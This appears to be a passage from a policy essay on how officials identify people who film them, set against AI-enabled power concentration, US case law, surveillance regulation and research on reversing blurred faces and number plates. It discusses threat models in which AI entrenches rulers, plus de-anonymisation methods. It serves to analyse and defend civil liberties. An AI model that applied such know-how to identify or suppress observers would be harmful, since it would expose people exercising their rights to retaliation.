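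In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gives a broader account of three routes to concentrated power. The first is a power grab, such as a coup. The second is economic. A company or country could grow rich enough to bypass existing institutions, and a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less financial reason to keep its citizens healthy and content. The third is "epistemic interference", which erodes most people's ability to understand what is happening and to act together. 80,000 Hours expects the three to reinforce one another and doubts that the third would be enough alone.

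Deterring people from recording fits best under epistemic interference, although the article's own examples are secrecy about AI development, the speed of change, biased AI advisers and persuasion campaigns. Without video of an arrest, people lack a much simpler kind of fact, but they need such facts to tell whether their government is breaking the law.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they depended on people's work and participation. As AI takes over more of that work, competition pushes institutions to rely on it, and they then have less reason to respond to what people want.

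On this account, people could keep filming, but their videos would matter less. Exposure worries a police chief because the department needs recruits, witnesses and jurors who trust it, and because the mayor needs votes. A department that patrolled with machines and got its evidence from sensors would need less of that trust. It would have no need to retaliate against Ana, because her video could circulate without changing anything.

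In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that autocracies have needed people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how cruel most people are willing to be. He also imagined an AI that could examine billions of conversations, find disloyalty as it formed and help a government stamp it out. Such an AI could easily find a network of observers, because observers have to tell one another where to go. The essay, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in democracies too. Amodei sells the technology he is warning about, so he knows it well but also benefits if people think it is powerful.

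In all these accounts, the automation of work and force matters more than the loss of any one check. Citizen monitoring probably matters most before that automation is complete, while human officers still make arrests and human officials still decide whether to obey.

### From one observer to an entrenched government

The path from a frightened observer to lasting power concentration has at least seven links, and the evidence gets thinner along the way.

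| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Officials identify people who film them | Observed | Agents called observers by name and led them to their homes |
| Officials threaten or penalise some of them | Threats observed, some penalties disputed | Videos show the threats, but the reasons for lost travel privileges are unproven |
| Fewer people film | Plausible | Some observers stopped, but nobody has counted recordings |
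| More abuse goes unseen | Plausible | Bystander videos have exposed false official accounts within days |
| The public resists less | Plausible, with mixed evidence | Large protests followed some videos and not others |
| Leaders weaken courts, elections or the press | Speculative as a result of the earlier links | Many governments have done this for other reasons |
| AI makes the new order very hard to reverse | Speculative | It depends on AI that no government yet has |

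The best-supported of the plausible links is that fewer recordings would leave more abuse unseen. Without bystanders' videos, the truth about Alex Pretti's death might have stayed hidden much longer, as a federal agent's role in killing Ruben Ray Martinez did.

It is less clear that people would resist less if they saw fewer videos of police abuse. Frazier's video helped set off enormous protests, but ten years of famous videos did not visibly reduce police shootings, so losing such videos might change less than expected. Police could also suppress resistance without affecting recording, as the study of face recognition purchases in China suggests.

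The sixth link requires that leaders who escape embarrassment over their police go on to defy a court or rig an election. Some leaders have done such things openly, and others whose police faced little scrutiny have never tried. Unseen police abuse could help a leader who already wanted to take such steps, for example by letting officers intimidate opposition organisers without a public outcry, but it would not create that ambition.

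80,000 Hours argues that people in a fully automated economy would have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to match the government's, so strikes and uprisings would achieve little. AI systems could also keep applying a dictator's values after the dictator dies. If this is right, people would have to object before automation went that far, so they would need to know early what their government was doing.

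Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the last five links has a 50 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The whole chain then has about a 3 per cent chance of holding, which is low but not negligible for an outcome that might be permanent. Real links can also hold partially and strengthen one another. An officer who got away with one unfilmed beating has less reason to fear punishment for the next, and as fewer people film, each of them becomes easier to single out.

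### A company with a face search

Companies can also use identification against people who hold them to account. In 2022 Madison Square Garden Entertainment, which runs large New York venues including Radio City Music Hall, began to bar lawyers whose firms were suing it. The ban applied to every lawyer at about 90 firms, including those not involved in the cases.

That November, Kelly Conlon, a lawyer from New Jersey, took her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show at Radio City. Guards stopped her soon after she came in, told her that face recognition had identified her, and made her leave while the children watched the show. Her firm was suing a restaurant connected to the company, but she had not worked on the case.

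The company could have written the same rule 20 years earlier, but it could not have enforced it, because no guard could remember thousands of lawyers' faces. Many law firms publish portraits of their staff, so the company could easily collect photos to match against. It said it wanted to stop opposing lawyers from gathering evidence outside the proper legal process. That might justify keeping out a lawyer working on an active case, but it hardly justifies keeping out a colleague accompanying a group of Girl Scouts. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, warned in January 2023 that the ban could discourage lawyers from taking cases against the company, including discrimination cases, though nobody has shown how many lawyers it discouraged.

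The company's list also included people who were not lawyers. Frank Miller, a graphic designer, went to Radio City for a concert with his parents in 2025. He said guards turned him away because he had once designed a T-shirt criticising the company's owner, James Dolan.

Companies usually have less power over a person than a state does. Missing a concert is a small penalty, and the company cannot arrest anyone or stop them at a border, as an immigration agency can. But companies also usually face fewer rules about how they use their power, and a critic can appeal only to the company or a court. A landlord, employer or supermarket chain with a similar list could do much more harm.

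### Whether suppliers can refuse

Governments buy much of their AI from companies. If those companies could refuse to help with surveillance, rulers would still need somebody's cooperation. Since late 2025, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has tested whether companies can refuse.

The US defence department used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, gave the company three days to accept. It refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also designated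 the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage.

According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, replied in effect that much of it is legal. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. The two positions are compatible, because each side may have meant a different activity. Even if the government promised to obey the law, it could still buy the data. DHS already buys some data of this kind, as its spending on broker and social media tools shows.

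Two courts have reached different conclusions about the punishment. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The judge found that the department could choose any supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties over the company's opinions. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled 2–1 for the government in a parallel case under a different law. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

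The judges in Washington had already disagreed at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, thought Hegseth had gone far beyond his powers. In California, by contrast, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's AI model, so the only difference was the government's distrust of Anthropic.

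On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

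A supplier can refuse, but the courts have not settled what the government may do to it in response. Even a refusal that survives in court can stop a surveillance project only if the supplier's rivals also refuse or can't do the work. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors and that none of them had raised its concerns. By late February his department had signed an agreement with Elon Musk's company xAI and was close to one with Google, Common Dreams reported.

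Anthropic's restrictions were also hard to enforce while they applied, because they existed only in the contract. The California court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude. If officials had used it to compile profiles of people who film soldiers or agents, Anthropic might never have known. The number plate lookups in Maine would not have needed Anthropic's cooperation.

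A serious argument against giving suppliers any veto is that a company creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of technology that missions depend on (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Thayer works at a think tank that supports the administration, and he filed a brief on its side, but his argument also has force for people who fear power concentration. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president, so a company that decides what a state may do has considerable power itself. Elected legislators could instead ban the government from buying people's location records without a warrant, and that law would apply whichever company it bought from.

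### Reasons to doubt the chain

Citizens recording with phones are only one of several checks on the government. Reporters obtained the Minneapolis memo on "agitators" and the manuals for Mobile Fortify, and lawyers in Maine used a court case to find the record that an agent had allegedly made on Carly Williams. They did this while officials were photographing observers, so Americans would still have other ways to learn what their government does if some recordings were lost.

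However, these other checks partly rely on citizens' recordings. The Maine lawsuit began with two women who had filmed agents threatening them. Leaks need insiders, and an agency that replaced most of its staff with software would have fewer. 80,000 Hours suggests that power might stay distributed anyway, because it expects voters, civil society and the media to defend their power hard "if they are able to tell what's going on". This is a good reason to think the chain would break somewhere, but it depends on people still being able to find out what officials do.

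East Germany is evidence that close surveillance does not guarantee a regime's survival. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where large numbers of police and soldiers had gathered. Siegbert Schefke and Aram Radomski, two dissidents from East Berlin, secretly filmed the march from a church tower. Schefke has said he left his flat over the roof to evade the Stasi men watching it. A West German journalist got the tape across the border, and West German television, which many East Germans could receive, showed it the next day. The broadcaster credited an Italian camera crew to protect the two men. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

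The recording played only a small part in the government's fall. The economy was failing, thousands of people were leaving through Hungary, and the Soviet Union would not send troops. In Leipzig the security forces held back. The case shows that surveillance is not enough to keep a government in power if the government can't or won't use force. The case is less reassuring about AI, because the East German state still needed its police to act. Schefke could also shake off a few men outside his building, but a network of plate readers between Berlin and Leipzig would have been much harder to avoid.

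In the summer of 2024, police in Bangladesh shot Abu Sayed, a student facing them with his arms spread, and video of the shooting helped turn a protest over government jobs into a revolt. Police killed many more people over the following weeks, but surveillance and police violence did not keep the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, in power. She fled in August after the army declined to fire on crowds to enforce a curfew.

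A government with enough soldiers willing to shoot may not need to identify anyone to keep power. In June 1989, Chinese troops killed hundreds of people in Beijing, and possibly thousands, while foreign journalists were in the city. The Communist Party is still in power. The party replaced and later imprisoned one general, Xu Qinxian, who refused to lead his troops into the capital. This weakens any claim that identification is necessary for entrenched rule. Identification is better understood as an easier method, available to governments that would not dare to order a massacre or could not count on soldiers to carry it out.

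AI can also strengthen oversight. Voigt and colleagues (2017) used language software to study body-camera transcripts of 981 traffic stops by police in Oakland. They found that officers spoke less respectfully to black drivers than to white ones, even after accounting for factors such as the officer's race and the reason for the stop. A supervisor watching a few videos would probably have missed this pattern. With newer models, a review board could search all of a department's footage for force that officers had not reported, and volunteers could line up dozens of clips of the same arrest.

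This makes each recording more useful and could make up for having modestly fewer of them. It can't help when nobody filmed an arrest, and for body-camera footage it depends on the police sharing the recordings. The researchers in Oakland could do their study because the police department gave them the footage.

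## What the law protects, and where it fails

Most American appeals courts have held that the Constitution protects people who film the police at work in public. They developed this right mainly in arrest cases, where an officer had stopped someone from filming and that person knew whom to sue. The right gives people much weaker protection when officials let them film and then identify them.

### The right to record

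In October 2007, Simon Glik, a lawyer, saw three officers arresting a young man on Boston Common and began filming them with his phone from about ten feet away. The officers arrested Glik under a Massachusetts law against secret recording, although he had held the phone in plain view. A court dismissed the charges, and Glik sued. In *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for a region that includes Maine and Massachusetts, called filming officials in public "a basic, vital, and well-established liberty". The words "well-established" mattered because officers don't have to pay damages unless the law was already clear when they acted. Boston paid Glik $170,000.

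Illinois once made it a felony to record a conversation without everyone's consent, and recording a police officer could bring up to 15 years in prison. The ACLU wanted to record officers openly and sued before any of its staff were arrested. In *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), the Seventh Circuit blocked prosecutors from applying the law to such recordings, reasoning that a right to publish a recording would mean little if the state could forbid making it. Judge Richard Posner dissented, partly because crime victims and informants also talk to officers in public and may not want a stranger to record them.

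*Gericke v. Begin* (2014) set the most important limit. Carla Gericke tried to film a traffic stop in New Hampshire at night. The First Circuit held that the right to film covers traffic stops, but that police may restrict filming if they have reasonable grounds, beyond disliking the camera, to think it is interfering with their work or soon will. Ana, across the street from the courier, is well within the right. Observers who follow ICE cars or blow whistles are in a weaker position because they are doing more than filming.

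Other appeals courts have since agreed, including the Third and Fifth Circuits in 2017 and the Tenth in 2022. In 2023 the Fourth Circuit held that the Constitution also protects livestreaming a traffic stop. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, held in *Ness v. City of Bloomington* (2021) that filming matters of public interest in a public park is protected speech, though the woman in that case was filming a mosque and its neighbours rather than the police. The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on the right to film officers.

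Even where people have a right to record the police, they can lose in court. In *Frasier v. Evans* (2021), the Tenth Circuit gave immunity to Denver officers who had allegedly retaliated against a man for filming them in 2014. Their department had taught them that people could film, but the court held that only judges' rulings could make the law clear enough to hold the officers liable. Under *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), a claim that an arrest was retaliation usually fails if the officer had valid grounds for the arrest, even if the officer was angry about a video.

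### No right to film unidentified

When Colleen Fagan told an agent in Maine that she had a right to record in public, he replied, "Exactly, that's what we're doing," according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine. He was largely correct about the law, since her right to film him did not bar him from filming her.

The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, does not help much either. The Supreme Court wrote in 1973 that nobody can reasonably expect their face to be a mystery to the world, and number plates exist so that people can read them. The court did require a warrant for a week of someone's phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), because such records reveal so much about a person's life. A long history of plate-reader sightings raises a similar concern, but a single photograph in a car park reveals far less.

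Face search also gets around an older protection. Under *Brown v. Texas* (1979), police can't punish someone for refusing to give her name if they have no reason to suspect her of anything. Ana can therefore decline to tell an officer who she is, but he can still get her name by photographing her and searching a gallery. The Supreme Court has also protected anonymous pamphlets and the membership lists of campaign groups, but those cases were about laws and orders that forced people to disclose something, and no one forces Ana to disclose anything when software recognises her.

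American constitutional law therefore mostly restricts what officials do with a name once they have it. To win a retaliation case, Ana would have to show that the First Amendment protected her filming, that officials then did something that would deter an ordinary person from filming again, and that they did it because she had filmed. That motive is hardest to prove when officials can impose the penalty without giving a reason. For example, border officers can send any returning traveller for extra inspection, and the government can withdraw Global Entry at its discretion, although using either to punish speech is unlawful.

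### Why fear is hard to take to court

In the late 1960s the US Army collected information on civilians' political activities, mostly by sending agents to public meetings and reading the news. People who thought they were in its files sued, arguing that the programme discouraged them from speaking. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled against them five to four. It held that a "subjective chill" was not enough to bring a case and that plaintiffs needed a specific injury or the threat of one.

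*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made this harder. Lawyers and journalists who spoke to people abroad feared that the government was intercepting their calls, but they had little hope of proving it because the surveillance was secret. Some flew overseas to talk in person instead. The court held, again by five to four, that a future injury must be "certainly impending" and that spending money to avoid a danger they could not prove did not count as an injury.

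These rulings exclude many of the people whom identification may deter. Carly Williams can point to a phone call and a border stop, but someone who stays at home because she has heard about a database can point only to her fear. If agents had kept their record on Williams without acting on it, she would probably never have learned of it, and even if she had, her case would have been much weaker.

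Groups may find it easier to show an injury. In the 1980s, immigration agents secretly recorded services at Arizona churches that were sheltering Central American refugees. The Ninth Circuit held in 1989 that the churches could sue because they said members had stopped coming, which harmed the churches themselves regardless of how each member felt. By the same reasoning, an observer network might be able to sue if it could show that it had lost volunteers.

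People who have already suffered retaliation can struggle to get a court order, or injunction, against further retaliation. In 1976, Los Angeles police stopped Adolph Lyons over a burnt-out tail light and choked him until he passed out. He asked for an injunction against such chokeholds. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that he could sue for damages but could not get an injunction unless he showed that officers were likely to choke him again.

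This leaves observers in an awkward position, because if they stop filming they are unlikely to encounter agents again, but the government can cite continued filming as evidence that its conduct has not deterred them. In Maine, lawyers for Elinor Hilton and Fagan told the judge that the two women had passed up chances to record, but had submitted no evidence of it. The government stressed that both women remained free to observe.

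Lyons could at least seek money from his city. A federal statute lets people sue state and local officers for constitutional violations, but it does not cover federal agents. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), Robert Boule, who owned an inn near the Canadian border, said a Border Patrol agent had shoved him and, after he complained, prompted a tax audit and other inquiries into his affairs. The Supreme Court held that he could not seek damages from the agent for retaliation. People can sue the United States for some ordinary wrongs, such as assault, but not for violations of free speech. If federal agents quietly penalise an observer, the observer may therefore have no claim for damages and, under *Lyons*, no right to an injunction.

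If she qualifies for an injunction, it may protect few people besides her. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a dispute over birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably cannot issue universal injunctions, which protect everyone a policy affects, including people who have not sued. An injunction can go only as far as necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. A class action can still cover a large group, but its members' claims must have enough in common for a court to decide them together. Observers will find this difficult to show because they encounter different agents in different places.

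### The Privacy Act and its exception

The Privacy Act of 1974 seems to fit observers' situation almost exactly. Congress passed it after Watergate and the exposure of the Army's files on civilians. It forbids federal agencies to keep a record "describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment". An entry noting that Ana filmed an arrest outside a pharmacy is such a record. The ban may also cover material kept outside an agency's organised sets of records. In *Albright v. United States* (1980), a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, applied it to a videotape of a meeting that the agency had not added to any such set. Photographs on an agent's phone might be covered for the same reason.

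An agency may still keep such a record if a statute or the person it describes authorises it, or if it is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity". The agency initially decides whether this exception applies, so an official who counts filming as obstruction can apply it to an observer. DHS's policy, as the Maine court summarised it, is looser than the statute because it allows records that are pertinent to *or* within the scope of such activity, but an internal policy cannot override the law.

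Courts also disagree about how long the exception lasts. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), the Ninth Circuit ordered the bureau to delete a 2004 memo about the people who ran the website Antiwar.com, because keeping it no longer served any law enforcement activity. The D.C. Circuit had held in 1996 that an agency could keep a record if it had a valid reason when it made the record. The disagreement matters a great deal for a photograph that DHS may store for 15 years.

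The Privacy Act's remedies are also weak. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents. Someone seeking damages must show that the agency broke it intentionally or wilfully and, since *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), that she lost money as a result. An observer who stopped filming out of fear usually has no financial loss. Agencies can also exempt many law enforcement files from the rules that let people see and correct their records, so an observer may not find out that a file on her exists. The Maine plaintiffs rely on the Constitution instead. Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026) lists four First Amendment claims, two challenging the collection and storage of observers' information and two challenging the threats.

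### Four lawsuits

The strongest court order for people who record federal agents came from Los Angeles. Journalists, legal observers, protesters and two press organisations sued in June 2025 over tear gas and projectiles that agents had fired at them. Judge Hernan Vera issued a preliminary injunction that September. He cited an "avalanche of evidence", including declarations from nearly 50 people, and found that Kristi Noem's public statements had endorsed the agents' practice. DHS pointed to its written limits on force, but he thought there had been too many violations for those policies to excuse.

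In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit agreed that the plaintiffs would probably prove retaliation but found the injunction too broad (Gould, 2026, *LA Press Club v. Noem*). It protected people who were not part of the case and exempted journalists and observers even from lawful orders to disperse. The injunction also required two audible warnings before agents used crowd-control weapons, which the judges thought would lead to endless arguments about what people had heard. The judges approved a ban on firing at people's heads and other sensitive areas.

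On July 10, Vera issued a narrower injunction that covers the named plaintiffs and members of the two organisations (Vera, 2026, *Order Granting Revised Preliminary Injunction*). The government argued that the operation had wound down, but he found persuasive evidence that attacks were continuing. According to one declaration, in February DHS officers in Ventura pepper-sprayed and threw down two people who were following and filming them. Another declaration came from a man who lost an eye to a projectile in March. Under the wording Vera accepted, agents may not clear protected people from a public street to stop them recording, but may clear them if they are obstructing federal operations, vandalising property or part of a crowd that poses an immediate threat.

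The injunction still appeared to be in force in early December. It covers the use of force and dispersal, and the disputes Vera described were not about face searches. It gives a reporter in the press club more protection against rubber bullets, but probably no new protection against an agent who photographs her and looks her up.

In Minnesota, a broader order was in force for less than ten days. Six people who had observed or protested against the immigration operation there sued in December 2025 on behalf of everyone who recorded, observed or protested against it. On January 16 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) ordered agents not to retaliate against or pepper-spray people engaged in "peaceful and unobstructive protest activity", and not to stop drivers without reasonable suspicion that they were forcibly obstructing agents.

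The Eighth Circuit soon paused the order temporarily, and on January 26, two days after agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, suspended it until the court could decide the appeal. In *Tincher v. Noem* (2026), the judges called relief for such a large group "just a universal injunction by another name". They had watched the videos in the case and saw peaceful observers mixing with people who blocked vehicles, so they doubted that one ruling could settle everyone's claims. They also thought that an order not to retaliate merely told agents to obey the law. An agent would have to guess what the judge would count as peaceful, and a wrong guess could put him in contempt of court.

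Judge Raymond Gruender partly dissented. He noted that the Supreme Court had allowed temporary relief for a class before deciding whether the class was valid, and he thought trained agents could understand an order not to pepper-spray peaceful people. He seems to have the better argument on the pepper-spray provision, because it names a specific act. The majority also reasoned that suspending an order to follow the law would do little harm, but such an order lets a judge quickly punish an agent who breaks it, which a judge could not otherwise do.

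The plaintiffs amended their complaint in February to add press organisations (ACLU's *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2026). O'Neal reported that in September a judge dismissed an ACLU suit over the treatment of protesters and observers in Minnesota, apparently the same case.

The Maine case is the closest of the four to identification. In March, Judge John Woodcock refused an emergency order for Hilton and Fagan. He found their accounts "detailed and credible" but contrasted their two affidavits with the nearly 50 declarations in the Los Angeles case. He also found that the women had not proved that a database of observers existed, that their names were in one, or that agents had followed a policy. He thought training and discipline might be enough for a few agents who broke the rules, but that a court would need to do more about an agency-wide policy. He added that the videos confirmed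 what had happened to the women and that he did not condone it.

The observers' lawyers have since obtained the record on Williams and a DHS witness's testimony about the drives to observers' homes. In June an agent led Hilton to her own address, which is directly relevant to whether the conduct is likely to recur. The lawyers asked for a preliminary injunction on October 2 and filed their final written argument on October 16. No ruling had appeared by late November.

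Gathering this evidence risked exposing other observers. The government demanded documents from the plaintiffs, who claimed a First Amendment right to withhold some of them. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hilton v. Noem* shows that the government's filings in this dispute included material from a whistle training and a list of people in a chat group. A magistrate judge temporarily sealed most of these exhibits and let three witnesses testify under pseudonyms. A network that sues an agency over identification may therefore have to fight to keep its members' names from that agency.

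*Common Cause v. Mullin*, filed in September 2026, challenges conduct across the country. The Campaign Legal Center, which represents Khalili and Common Cause, alleges that senior officials directed a policy of targeting observers. The defendants include the FBI, the Justice Department and the immigration agencies. After *CASA*, a large membership group as plaintiff could make a broad order easier to justify. But the lawyers still have to prove that the policy exists, which Hilton and Fagan failed to do in March. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

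### How agents would recognise a protected observer

Hilton and Fagan wanted an order that covered only the two of them. At the hearing in Maine, the government's lawyers questioned how an agent in a car park would know that the woman filming him was one of the two. Woodcock wrote that Hilton and Fagan's lawyers had not answered this. He worried that agents would have to treat every observer as if the order covered her, which would turn it into a general injunction.

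Together with the Minnesota ruling, this leaves very little room for an order protecting observers. An order protecting all observers is too broad, and one protecting two of them is hard to follow because agents do not know who the two are. Agents could carry photographs of the women or run a face search on everyone who films, but then the order would require the identification that the women were suing to stop.

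DHS made a similar objection in Los Angeles, and Vera rejected it. He had invited the plaintiffs to suggest how officers might recognise protected people. They refused, arguing that news breaks too suddenly for everyone to put on a special shirt or lanyard, and that people should not have to identify themselves to exercise their rights. They also argued that the order banned only conduct that was already illegal, so the government had no legitimate interest in knowing who was covered. Vera found this persuasive at that stage. Under his order, people have to prove that they belong to the protected group only if they later ask the court to enforce the order.

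Vera's approach works best for clear acts such as firing at someone's head, which an agent can avoid without knowing who the person is. It works less well for photographing people, since an agent may have a good reason to photograph someone who has just threatened him.

The recognition problem also matters much less for stored records. An agency can search its systems for four plaintiffs' names, delete any records it should not have and report to the judge. ICE had already run such a search for Hilton and Fagan before the March ruling. An order about records could therefore be narrow enough to satisfy *CASA* and still be easy for the agency to follow. However, it would help only people who had sued, and the court would have to trust the agency's search or find someone to check it.

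### Rules on the technology itself

A law that directly restricted face searches would avoid many of these difficulties, because an observer would not have to prove why an agent had searched for her. Existing and proposed rules differ in who they apply to.

| Rule | Covers people who record? | Who can enforce it? | What would defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and local bans in the US | Yes, against state or city police | Varies, and in some places the person searched can sue | They do not bind federal agents |
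| Bills in Congress | Yes, against federal agencies | Individuals and states, under the main proposals | Congress has not passed them |
| EU limits on live identification | Yes, in public places | National regulators | Exceptions for serious crime and threats to life |
| EU limits on later searches | Partly | National regulators | A link to a criminal offence |
| British law | Only through general privacy and equality rules | Courts and the data protection regulator | Wide police discretion |

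In 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition, and more than a dozen others followed. Police can sometimes get around these bans. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

Maine has one of the strictest state laws on face recognition. Since 2021 it has barred state and local officials from using the technology in most cases. Police can request a search to identify a suspect if they have probable cause to believe the person committed a serious crime. Filming an arrest does not meet that standard, so a Portland police officer could not lawfully have run a search on Hilton or Fagan for recording him. The law did not apply to the federal agents who filmed them. A state that tried to extend such a ban to federal agents would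 probably lose in court after the Ninth Circuit's ruling on California's identification law.

Only Congress can readily close that gap. The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which Senator Markey and other Democrats first introduced in 2020, would stop federal agencies from using the technology until Congress passed a law specifically allowing it. In February 2026, Markey and several colleagues proposed a narrower bill, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act. It would ban ICE and Customs and Border Protection from using face recognition, require them to delete the data they collected and let individuals sue. Neither bill appears to have become law, and any still pending in early January 2027 will lapse. The narrower bill would leave the FBI free to search faces from protest videos, as it did in Minneapolis.

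The European Union distinguishes between live and later identification. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, a member state must have passed a law allowing it, and police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. An officer who pointed a phone at Ana and got her name within seconds would probably break this ban, since filming is not one of the listed crimes.

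If the officer took her photograph back to the station and searched for a match the next day, weaker rules would apply. Police need approval within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a possible suspect from facts linked to an offence. The search must have some connection to a crime, a threat or a missing person, though the crime need not be serious. An officer who suspected Ana of obstruction could probably meet that test. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay them, possibly until December 2027. The Act exempts national security entirely.

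Hungary shows why the timing of a search matters. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law aimed at banning Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended banned events. Attendance was punishable by a fine, and such a minor offence could not justify a live search under the AI Act, but the government could argue that comparing still pictures afterwards was not live. People could complain to a regulator, though the Act gives them no right to compensation. Huge crowds still marched in Budapest that June, and police said they would not penalise those who took part.

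The AI Act also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, as Clearview AI did. European regulators had already fined the company tens of millions of euros under older privacy laws. They have had difficulty collecting the money because Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes their authority.

Britain has no statute specifically on police face recognition, but its courts have been more willing than American ones to hear complaints about it. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police's use of live face recognition cameras near him while he was shopping in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. The system almost immediately deleted the faces of people who were not on a watchlist, so he could not prove that it had scanned him. The courts heard his case anyway, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for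 him. It held that the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

That ruling required clearer rules but did not ban the technology, and police use has grown since. In late 2024 South Wales Police introduced a phone app that lets officers photograph someone and search for a match. The app is similar in purpose to Mobile Fortify, but the force says it does not keep the photographs. Officers use it on people who refuse to give their details or seem to have given false ones, which could include someone filming. The Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025.

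Under European human rights law, which binds Britain, storing a record can also be a violation in itself. Police had kept dozens of entries about John Catt, a peace campaigner in his eighties, in a "domestic extremism" database because he attended protests where other people had committed offences. He had no convictions, and the entries had led to no arrest or travel ban. In 2019, when he was 94, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that keeping them had violated his right to private life. The court later applied the same right to face recognition in Nikolay Glukhin's case. Under *Laird*, an American court might have asked Catt to show that the file had injured him.

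The most likely search in the Pantos case was of a number plate, and none of these face recognition rules would have stopped it. A 1994 federal law restricts the release of drivers' personal details from state vehicle records, but it exempts any government agency carrying out its functions. States have more control here because the records are theirs. New York passed a law in 2019 that bars immigration agencies from its driver records without a court order. The Trump administration sued to overturn it, and a federal judge dismissed the case in December 2025. Other states could copy that law without regulating federal agents directly, but agents could still buy plate-reader data from private companies.

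## Technical protections for those who record, and controls on those who search

Ana can use some protections without waiting for a court or Congress. Most cover only one stage of a recording's life, and some protect other people instead of her. Blurring, for example, can hide the faces in her video, but her own face isn't in it.

### Cleaning up the video

A phone can store the time, the place and its own model in a video's metadata. *Failure to Enroll* (Marin, 2024) describes software that protesters use to "scrub" such details from pictures, and a blurring tool in the messaging app Signal. If Ana scrubs her video, people who download it can't read these details in the file. But an agency can still ask the platform which account posted the video, and her voice may be on the soundtrack.

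Blurring a face hides less than it seems to. In 2012 YouTube introduced a tool that blurs every face in a video, and suggested using it for protest footage. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks trained on faces blurred with this tool could pick the right person out of 40 more than half the time, compared with 2.5% of the time for random guessing.

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, which spreads the detail out but may not destroy it. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, reversed the process on pictures of number plates. Given a blurred picture *y*, their program looked for a picture *x* that made the difference

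|*y* − blur(*x*)|

as small as possible. Plate-reading software got 35 per cent of the characters right on lightly blurred plates and 88 per cent after the reversal. With a heavier blur, the reversal raised the score from 26 to 60 per cent.

The same method failed against coarse pixelation, which replaces each block of the picture with its average colour. Many different plates produce the same few blocks, so the program cannot recover the original. Mahloujifar and colleagues gave their program the exact blur settings, which a real investigator might have to guess. They also did not test it on real people's faces, for ethical reasons. The result on plates still matters, because agents seem to have found most of the observers through their cars.

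Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022), in *Fantômas*, tested 15 methods of hiding a face. They trained a model on pairs of clear and altered pictures, then used it to restore altered pictures of 300 other people before running a face search. Eleven of the methods were at least partly reversible, including blurring, pixelation and a black bar over the eyes. Methods that replaced the whole face with an artificial one were among the few that still worked after restoration, when the search identified the right person in at most 15 per cent of cases.

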